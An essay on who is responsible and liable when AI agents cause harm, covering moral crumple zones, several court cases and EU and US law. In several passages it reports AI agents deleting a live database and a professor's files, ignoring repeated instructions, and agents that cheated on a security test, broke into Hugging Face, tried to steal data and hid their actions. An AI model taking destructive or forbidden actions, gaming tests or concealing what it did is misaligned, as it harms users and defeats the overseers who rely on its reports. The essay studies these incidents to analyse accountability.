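When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* questions whether a chatbot that had just played a part in a major mistake could assign blame accurately.

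The statement about staging is worth checking because it affects how to divide the blame. If the agent's reasoning before the deletion shows the same assumption, the agent was careless about where the data was but wasn't willing to destroy a live database. Railway's failure to separate test data from live data would then matter more.

The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule, which it quoted as forbidding destructive *git* commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover what the agent had done. The agent may still have broken the spirit of that rule, as well as a blunter instruction never to guess. But Crane tells readers that the agent listed its safety rules and admitted breaking every one, which makes the written safeguards sound more complete than they were. Whoever wrote a rule about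 git and relied on it to protect a database also bears some blame.

The agent's confession doesn't mention the token's broad access, Railway's lack of a delay or the lack of a recent copy elsewhere. Crane had asked the agent only about its own conduct, so the fact that it accepted all the blame doesn't show that the companies deserve less.

### Whether blaming a machine protects people

An AI model's confession could change whom people blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chatted through a messaging app, in some cases with replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants held the other person less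 responsible if the AI had been involved. In both experiments, people seem to have blamed a human less because a machine was involved.

These experiments didn't test whether a machine's apology has the same effect. Studies of apologising robots have mostly measured whether people trust the robot again, not how much they blame its maker. A researcher could give two groups the PocketOS story, include the confession for only one, and ask both how much they blame each company. If the group that read the confession blamed Railway and Cursor less, it would be protecting the companies without providing any evidence in their favour.

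Crane himself is a counterexample, since he read the confession and still blamed Cursor and Railway. But he had spent a day dealing with the damage and knew how the systems fitted together. Someone who reads only a headline may react differently. In November, an agent deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then blamed its "own carelessness". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* put those words in its headline, and people who read only the headline don't learn what the software allowed the agent to delete.

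### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the nearest human for what a machine did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the wings began to lose lift. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through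 the controls what the other was doing.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the system's feedback and the pilots' training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had left them badly prepared for the few minutes when they had to fly the plane themselves.

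The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down, possibly at a television programme. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

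Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. With the Therac-25, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technician couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. Her cases can't show how common the mistake is, but an experiment supports part of her argument. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. People put more blame on whichever one made an error, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human.

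This seems to conflict with the experiments in which machines drew blame away from people. One possible explanation is that someone who has handed over a decision can look uninvolved, while someone sitting at the wheel looks as though they could have intervened.

Coding agents often put people in this role by asking them to approve commands. A programmer might approve 300 commands a day, most of them harmless, and one might delete a live database. The log would show that she pressed "approve". But the command in the PocketOS case identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and nothing in it showed that the data was live. If she saw only a command like that, her approval was hardly a decision to delete the database. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal could make this problem worse if a company gave the job of taking responsibility to someone with no power to change the system.

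An investigator can check whether it is fair to blame the programmer by showing the same screen to other competent programmers, amid the same stream of routine requests and with the same few seconds to decide. If nearly all of them refuse the command, the first programmer was careless. If most approve it, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the screen or relied on her as the safeguard.

Crane fits Elish's description only partly. He didn't know what the token could do, but he chose the tools and ran the company that relied on them. An employee whom PocketOS had told to use Cursor would fit it much better.

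## How courts and legislatures assign liability

When a customer sues over backups that a coding agent deleted, the court has to decide who pays. It can do that with a rule that connects her loss to a person or a company, without deciding whether the agent is reckless or whether anyone should resent it.

Courts and legislatures mostly use three rules to assign liability. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often even if they were careful. Liability for an agent's acts makes a person or company pay for wrongs committed by someone acting on its behalf, as an employer pays when its driver runs someone over during a delivery.

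Neither negligence nor product liability depends on what goes on inside the machine. Liability for an agent's acts is harder to apply, because an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and it is unclear whether software can commit one. Courts have mostly avoided the problem by treating a computer as its owner's tool. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) discusses a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the court wrote. That reasoning made sense when people had written every instruction the computer followed, but it fits a trained model less well.

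### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept requests after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused the refund.

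In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean, in its own words and not the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, like any other page.

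Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless about it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a financial loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct information could be reached with one click. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline also mentioned its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

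The Air Canada case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The airline offered no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot, so the tribunal had little evidence of carelessness besides the wrong answer. Sookman thinks a better-prepared company might argue that it wasn't negligent even though its chatbot was inaccurate. He also mentions a report that Air Canada's chatbot didn't use AI. A company that thoroughly tested its language model could still win a negligence case if the model gives one wrong answer in 10,000.

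### Google's AI summaries

In Germany, two related publishing companies won a case without having to prove carelessness. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the companies' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results, began with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised victims. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

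The publishers complained on 2 February, but a similar summary appeared eight days later, so they asked a Munich court (LG München I, 2026) for an injunction. The court ruled on 28 May, and the judgment became widely known in June.

Google argued that it ran a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have published. As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), German courts had long held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links, and that the disputed text no longer appeared.

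The court rejected this because the summary was Google's own content. The AI had organised the answer in its own words and, above all, had made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google's existing privilege rested on the idea that people need search engines to use the internet, but they can find things without AI summaries. Being able to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, just as a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked pages didn't contain the false claims.

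The German rule the court applied allows an injunction without fault and without anyone having believed the statement. The summary could therefore be Google's own statement even though it expressed nobody's conviction. The court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and nobody held it.

The publishers won an order but no damages. The order, which also applies outside Germany, prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google must also pay 80% of the court fees. The court did not decide whether Google would have had to check the summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice.

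Google announced an appeal, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026). Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which may go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle, and the claimant lost because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

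The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion within days of the Munich ruling. A perfume maker had complained that AI summaries named its brands next to cheap imitations. The court held that the summaries were only a new way of displaying search results and that Google had no "decisive influence" over their content. The outcomes are easy to reconcile, since the Berlin summary seems to have repeated its sources fairly accurately, while the Munich one invented a connection. But the courts disagree about who controls what the AI writes, and an appeal court will probably have to settle that.

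### The defence that California removed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, addresses the argument attributed to Air Canada. It applies to lawsuits against defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a federation of labour unions among its supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

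If the customer sues the company that supplied her coding agent, AB 316 leaves every other defence available to the company, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

| What the company might argue | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the backups by itself | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen a deletion like this | Allowed |
| The backups were already corrupt, so the deletion cost her nothing | Allowed |
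| The hosting company let one command destroy everything | Allowed, to show another party's fault |
| The company tested the agent carefully | Allowed, because she still has to prove negligence |

The foreseeability defence may let companies make part of the argument that AB 316 bars. Matthias argued that manufacturers can't predict what a learning machine will do, and a lawyer could use the same point as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Much will depend on how precisely a court expects the company to have foreseen the harm. If it is enough to foresee that coding agents sometimes delete things, the defence will rarely succeed after the Replit and PocketOS incidents. AB 316 will have changed little if the company had to foresee the specific deletion that caused the harm.

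### The EU's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

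The EU's Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble lists AI as a kind of software, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and in judging this a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

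Several of the changes matter particularly for AI:

- A manufacturer can usually escape liability if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It can't do so if the defect came from software or updates that it controls, or from its failure to supply a safety update.
- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
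- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut it.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's app.
- A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to the victim.

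These rules would help someone who knows that an agent deleted her files but has no access to the model or its test results. They also address part of Matthias's worry, because a manufacturer that keeps control of its software can't excuse a defect merely by showing that it appeared after release. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

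Its biggest limit is that only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work.

| Loss, assuming the product was defective | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a company's backups | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
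| A chatbot's mistake costs a passenger $650 | No, because nothing on the list was damaged |
| An AI summary calls a publisher a fraud | No, because reputation isn't on the list |

Moffatt, the Munich publishers, PocketOS and the executive stuck outside the lift in Matthias's example would all have had to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

### When a model acts against instructions

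In the United States, people disagree about whether any law would make a developer pay if its model did something nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). According to a Taiwanese report, about 1,200 agents were involved, and they tried to steal data and hide what they had done (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

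A person who did this would probably have committed a crime. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. OpenAI's staff didn't intend the break-in. A functional account of intention, like the one O'Keefe and colleagues favour, might let a court find intent in the agent, but a court can't convict the agent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under current law.

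Weil's warning is most convincing when the developer was careful. A developer that gave a capable hacking agent an easy route to the internet might well be negligent, whatever the agent intended. But if the developer took every precaution that experts thought reasonable, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. State laws denying AI personhood don't help the victim, because they rule out suing the AI without making anyone else liable.

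Telling an agent not to do something is some evidence that the developer took care, but it is weak evidence when people in the industry know that agents sometimes ignore instructions, as Replit's agent did after eleven warnings. Employers can't escape liability just by forbidding something either. If a delivery firm bans speeding and its driver speeds anyway, the firm normally still pays for the crash.

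*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that courts should similarly treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human writer's errors, it should be liable for an AI's. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace doctors and lawyers with AI to avoid paying for mistakes. This rule would have settled the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own agents. It would do less to hold developers liable in general, because the deployer is usually another company. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes the remaining gaps in liability as especially serious for model developers.

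### Lawsuits, rules and the bills in Congress

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law works better than new regulation. A reasonable argument for this view is that a regulator has to know in advance which precautions to require, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find the best ones itself. But companies only have that reason if victims can win in court. Bessent's statement, read literally, describes a stricter rule than the one most American victims can rely on today.

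Two proposals in Congress would extend developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability. By 葉's account, an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time.

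Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc, her draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running a security test, so it could hardly have denied knowing that its agents might hack. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the dispute would therefore be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and OpenAI could win. Under Trahan's draft, reasonable safeguards would not be a defence.

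The politics of AI liability don't follow party lines. Hawley's call for regulation at a Senate hearing on rogue agents, which he chaired on 30 September, put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

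### How much developers should pay

Suppose a coding model earns its developer $6 million a year, and its mistakes cost other people $10 million. Thorough testing would cost $3 million and reduce those losses to $4 million. Assume courts would consider it negligent to skip the tests, and that every victim with a valid claim sues and wins. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful.

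| Rule | Developer's profit without testing | Developer's profit with testing | Losses left with victims after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | −$4 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Strict liability | −$4 million | −$1 million | None |

The developer does better by testing under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the $4 million in harm that remains. Under negligence, the victims bear it and the developer releases the model at a profit. Under strict liability, the developer bears it and loses money even after testing, so it has to find a better safeguard, raise its prices or withdraw the model. Supporters of strict liability see this as its main advantage, because the model costs $7 million in testing and harm but earns only $6 million. They can also argue that the developer knows far more than a victim or a judge about which further precautions might work.

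Opponents can reply that the $6 million leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If the model saves them another $5 million, withdrawing it does more harm than good. Supporters can answer that those customers would then accept a price rise large enough to cover the losses. This argument works for a coding service that charges per task, but it is harder to apply to a free service.

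Schneier calculates that if 10% of Google's search summaries contain mistakes, Google produces about 16,000 faulty ones every second. The figure is too high, because it assumes that every search returns a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would mean many potential claims. He accepts that the German ruling could be devastating for the product, but he would still welcome it if it forced Google to make serious errors very rare. In one such error, a summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender.

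Developers who publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint, because they can't supervise or withdraw the copies. Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose work Farrar describes, compare such models to foxes in medieval English law, which people tolerated although nobody owned them. The researchers would hold the creator of a low-risk open model liable only for deliberate malice or extreme carelessness. A New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips is more like a Pomeranian, because it has an obvious owner who can pay for the damage.

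Putting more liability on developers could also make other companies careless. If Anthropic had to pay for every database Claude deleted, Railway would have less reason to delay deletions and PocketOS less reason to keep a copy elsewhere. A court can reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the damages from others at fault, or by awarding less to a victim who neglected an obvious precaution. The EU directive allows both. The case for making the developer pay is strongest when the agent did something that neither the deployer nor the user asked for or could easily have prevented.

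Even under strict liability, victims can't collect more than a company has. The Berkman Klein researchers use "wolves" to mean high-risk agents that nobody controls and that might earn money and create further agents. If such agents caused a trillion dollars of damage, a developer worth a tenth of that would go bankrupt and most of the victims would get nothing. Like the agent with a $5,000 fund, the developer would have had too little to lose. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy's limit. For harm beyond that, lawsuits are a poor substitute for rules that developers must follow before they release or run such agents.

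## Who owes an explanation, and what it must contain

Suppose an insurer pays the customer for the backups that the coding agent deleted. She may still want to know why the agent deleted them, whether it could do so again, and who decided to give it access to her files. A company can pay her claim without telling her any of this.

### The person who asks "why?"

Many arguments for making AI explainable start with its users, because responsibility requires knowing what one is doing. A judge who lengthens a prison sentence because of a risk score she can't interpret doesn't fully know what she is doing.

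Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, accepts this argument but thinks it leaves out the defendant. People are responsible to someone as well as for something. The person a decision affects, whom he calls the responsibility patient, can demand reasons for it, so a judge who can't give them fails the defendant too.

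A chart of how much each input moved the score might help an engineer find a fault, but the defendant needs to know what the court held against him and whether it is true. Coeckelbergh notes that people don't normally expect a complete chain of causes when they ask why. A good explanation contains what the other person needs to know, and he suggests that companies find this out by asking the people their systems affect.

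For Coeckelbergh, technical tools that make a model more transparent are useful because they help people answer for decisions made with it. He assumes without argument that only humans can be responsible agents or really explain anything. But most of his argument would still hold if a model could answer for its own recommendations. If a judge chooses to follow a model's risk score, for example, the model can't give the judge's reasons for that choice or the court's reasons for choosing to use the system.

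He also worries about decisions that machines make too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, and asks whether society should allow so much automation there. But speed alone doesn't have to prevent an explanation. An officer who switched a missile defence system to automatic can still say why she did so and what she expected it to shoot at.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

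Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that a company can owe an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from strict liability in law.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, although he was driving as carefully as anyone could expect. On Shoemaker's view, the driver isn't answerable for the death, because it doesn't reflect any judgment that he stands by or has grounds to revise. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable. The child's parents can ask him to explain his part in the death, and he has to answer, though it may be enough to say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

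Here, unlike in strict liability, showing that he took care protects the driver from blame. But he still owes the parents the answer.

Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do something you had a reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, but he can still avoid wronging the parents again, as he would if he treated the death as having nothing to do with him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case and doesn't claim to have proved it.

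Smith could explain much of the same case without strict answerability. The way the man drove did reflect his judgment, so the parents can ask whether he was careful, and he can truthfully say yes. If the police have already told them he was careful, they seem to have little left to ask on Smith's view, but Kiener thinks they are still entitled to hear it from the driver.

Kiener's view is convincing when a child has died. But if a customer's backups were deleted and an independent investigator has sent her a reliable report, she may not need to hear about it from the company itself. She may still want an assurance about the future, which only the company can give.

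### Too many people to ask

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Suppose Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief break in fog for one. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Kiener counts both Carol and Dan as answerable. In a real case, he would add testers, designers, safety consultants and others. The size of someone's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should ask first, but even a small contributor owes an answer.

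There are too many answerable people to hold all of them to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener proposes that someone volunteer. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. He can now reply that the volunteers were already answerable, and that by stepping forward they let others hold them to account without injustice.

The number of people who are answerable depends on Kiener's assumption that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. This is plausible for a chief engineer, but less so for someone who spent a week labelling photographs of road signs. If these obligations belong mainly to organisations, far fewer parties are answerable. In the PocketOS case, four companies would be.

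Kiener also sets aside the question of whether people are responsible for what they fail to do. In this case, Railway failed to delay deletions, and PocketOS failed to keep a recent copy of its data elsewhere. If such omissions don't count as causes, his account could excuse the parties with the most to explain.

Kiener's account has a related problem with faults that didn't cause the harm. In another of his examples, Dan's settings make a car accelerate, but if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup safety system would have done the same. Kiener says only Dan owes the victims an answer. But the victims, and anyone else who drives that car, have good reason to ask Carol about the fault in her system too.

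The dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests. Punishing one person while others equally guilty go free is unjust, but being the first person asked a question is much less of a burden. If a parcel goes missing, the buyer asks the shop, and the shop asks the courier. A person harmed by an AI system can likewise start with the company she dealt with, which should then get answers from its suppliers. She mostly needs protection from companies that keep referring her to one another.

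Kiener argues that anyone who still sees a gap when nobody is to blame must explain why we would need blame once people reliably answered for the harm they caused. He allows blame when the answers reveal a fault. His approach may be enough when a company has been careful and honest, but a company has little reason to answer well if a bad answer has no consequences for it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications, similarly warns that an explanation is only a description if nobody judges it.

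### Whether a model can give the answer

A company that simply passes on an explanation written by its model hasn't acknowledged its own part in what happened. This would be true even if the explanation were perfect, though models' accounts of themselves are often unreliable. If the lorry driver posted the parents a printout from a recorder that captured everything about the accident, they would know exactly what happened, but he still wouldn't have answered them, because he wouldn't have acknowledged his part in it.

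A model that explains a bank's decision to a customer can't commit the bank to changing its policy, and if the explanation turns out to be false, nobody at the bank has broken their word. An employee who signs the explanation as her own gives the customer someone to come back to, and she can be at fault for signing it without checking. So a model can draft the explanation, but a person has to check it, correct it and vouch for it. If models turned out to be answerable in their own right, the customer might be entitled to the model's answer too, but the bank would still have to explain why it relied on the model.

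Vouching can become a formality. A clerk who signs hundreds of these letters a day is in much the same position as the programmer who approves 300 commands. The clerk needs the records, the power to reverse the decision, and enough time to use both.

Having an employee check every explanation costs money. If a bank refuses 10,000 loans a month and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of ten full-time staff. The bank could instead have a named manager vouch for how the model drafts routine letters, after checking a random sample, and have an employee spend an hour on each refusal that an applicant disputes. If applicants dispute 3% of refusals, that takes 300 hours a month. This seems acceptable for loans if refusals are easy to dispute. It would be a poor way to treat a bereaved family, who should hear from a person without having to complain first.

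### What to include

An adequate explanation has six parts, and for most of them the company needs records from before anyone complained.

| Part | What the model can supply | What the company needs to have in place |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A readable summary of a long log | The inputs, the outputs and every action the agent took, with times |
| Which system and version acted | Nothing reliable, since a model can be wrong about its own version | A record of the model version, instructions, tools and stored memory in use |
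| What is known about why | Its stated reasoning, and possible causes to test | The full transcript and continued access to that version, so that someone can rerun it |
| Who authorised it | Little beyond what its instructions mention | The names of those who approved this use, granted the permissions and could have stopped it |
| What will change | Suggestions | Records of similar incidents, and someone with authority to make the change |
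| How to contest it | Directions, if a procedure exists | A person or office with the power to reverse the decision |

Recording the version matters because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, developers update models after release and deployers change the instructions and documents around them.

Companies often have poor records of who authorised what. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that many teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, when they should intervene and whom they should then alert.

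When the company explains why something happened, it should also admit what it doesn't know. If it can't establish the cause because it deleted the logs, it has to explain that as well.

An explanation sometimes has to give more than the cause of a decision, because the person affected may also want to know what justifies it. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her postcode lowered her score, she still doesn't know why the bank thinks it fair to count her postcode. If nobody at the bank can explain that, the bank should probably stop counting it.

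### A refused loan

Marta, a self-employed courier, asks her bank for €12,000 to buy a van. An AI agent reads her bank statements and produces a risk score, and a loan officer then refuses the loan. When Marta asks why, she receives this reply:

> Our AI assistant carefully reviewed your application and found that it did not meet our lending criteria. It considered many factors, including your financial stability. We apologise for any disappointment.

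Every sentence in it may be true. But Marta can't tell what counted against her, so she can't spot a mistake, and the letter doesn't mention the officer who made the decision. An adequate reply might read:

> On 3 March I refused your application because our system gave it a risk score of 71, and our limit is 60. The system, version 4.2 of our statement reader, treated your monthly transfer of €400 as a repayment on a loan you hadn't declared. Your statements show that the money goes to your own savings account. I should have noticed that.
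>
> We ran the same version again on your original statements, and the score was over the limit in 18 of 20 runs. When we labelled the transfer as savings, it was over the limit in only 1 of 20. We don't know why the system misread the transfer.
>
> Jonas Weber, our head of lending, approved the system for loans of up to €15,000. He has now told officers to ask applicants about any undeclared loan before refusing them. We are also rechecking 212 earlier refusals.
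>
> My colleague Ana Ruiz will decide your application again by 20 March, without seeing the score. Please send her anything you would like her to consider. If you disagree with her decision, you can complain to the ombudsman at the address below.
>
> Petra Lang, loan officer

The model could have drafted much of this, but Lang answers for it by signing it.

An adequate explanation needn't admit a mistake. Suppose Marta earns €2,000 a month and really does spend €920 on loan repayments, while the bank's limit is 40% of income, or €800. The bank could then tell her in its letter that it would have approved the loan if her repayments had been €120 lower. It should still name the system and the people responsible, and tell her how to object.

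Coeckelbergh's argument covers this case better than Kiener's. A justified refusal may not be a harm the bank was obliged to guard against, but it is still a decision that affects Marta, and she can reasonably ask for the reasons.

### What EU law requires

A similar case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result, as the letter to Marta does. If the company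 says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company had to explain any discrepancy between the result it gave the customer and the one its profiling had actually produced. A plausible account of how such systems generally work would not have been enough.

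That ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in its Article 86. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives this right to a person if:

- a deployer made a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, in one of most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III;
- the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree;
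- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The article therefore matters most for decisions that the GDPR doesn't cover, including some that a person makes with a system's help. AlgoSoc argues that the overlap with the GDPR and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit Article 86's practical effect.

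Article 86 also requires less than the six parts above. The first paragraph of Lang's letter would probably satisfy it, since the article doesn't expressly require the deployer to say who authorised the system, what will change or how to object. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for official guidelines that interpret the right more broadly. It says an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also calls for companies to explain decisions covered by the right without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

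None of this would help the customer who lost her backups, because nobody used a high-risk system to make a decision about her.

The Act's logging duties cover some of the records that an explanation needs. DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* shows that providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* describes a similar duty for deployers. But Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a person who asks in the seventh month may find that the log is gone. A log that contains only a date and a score would also not be enough to rerun the decision.

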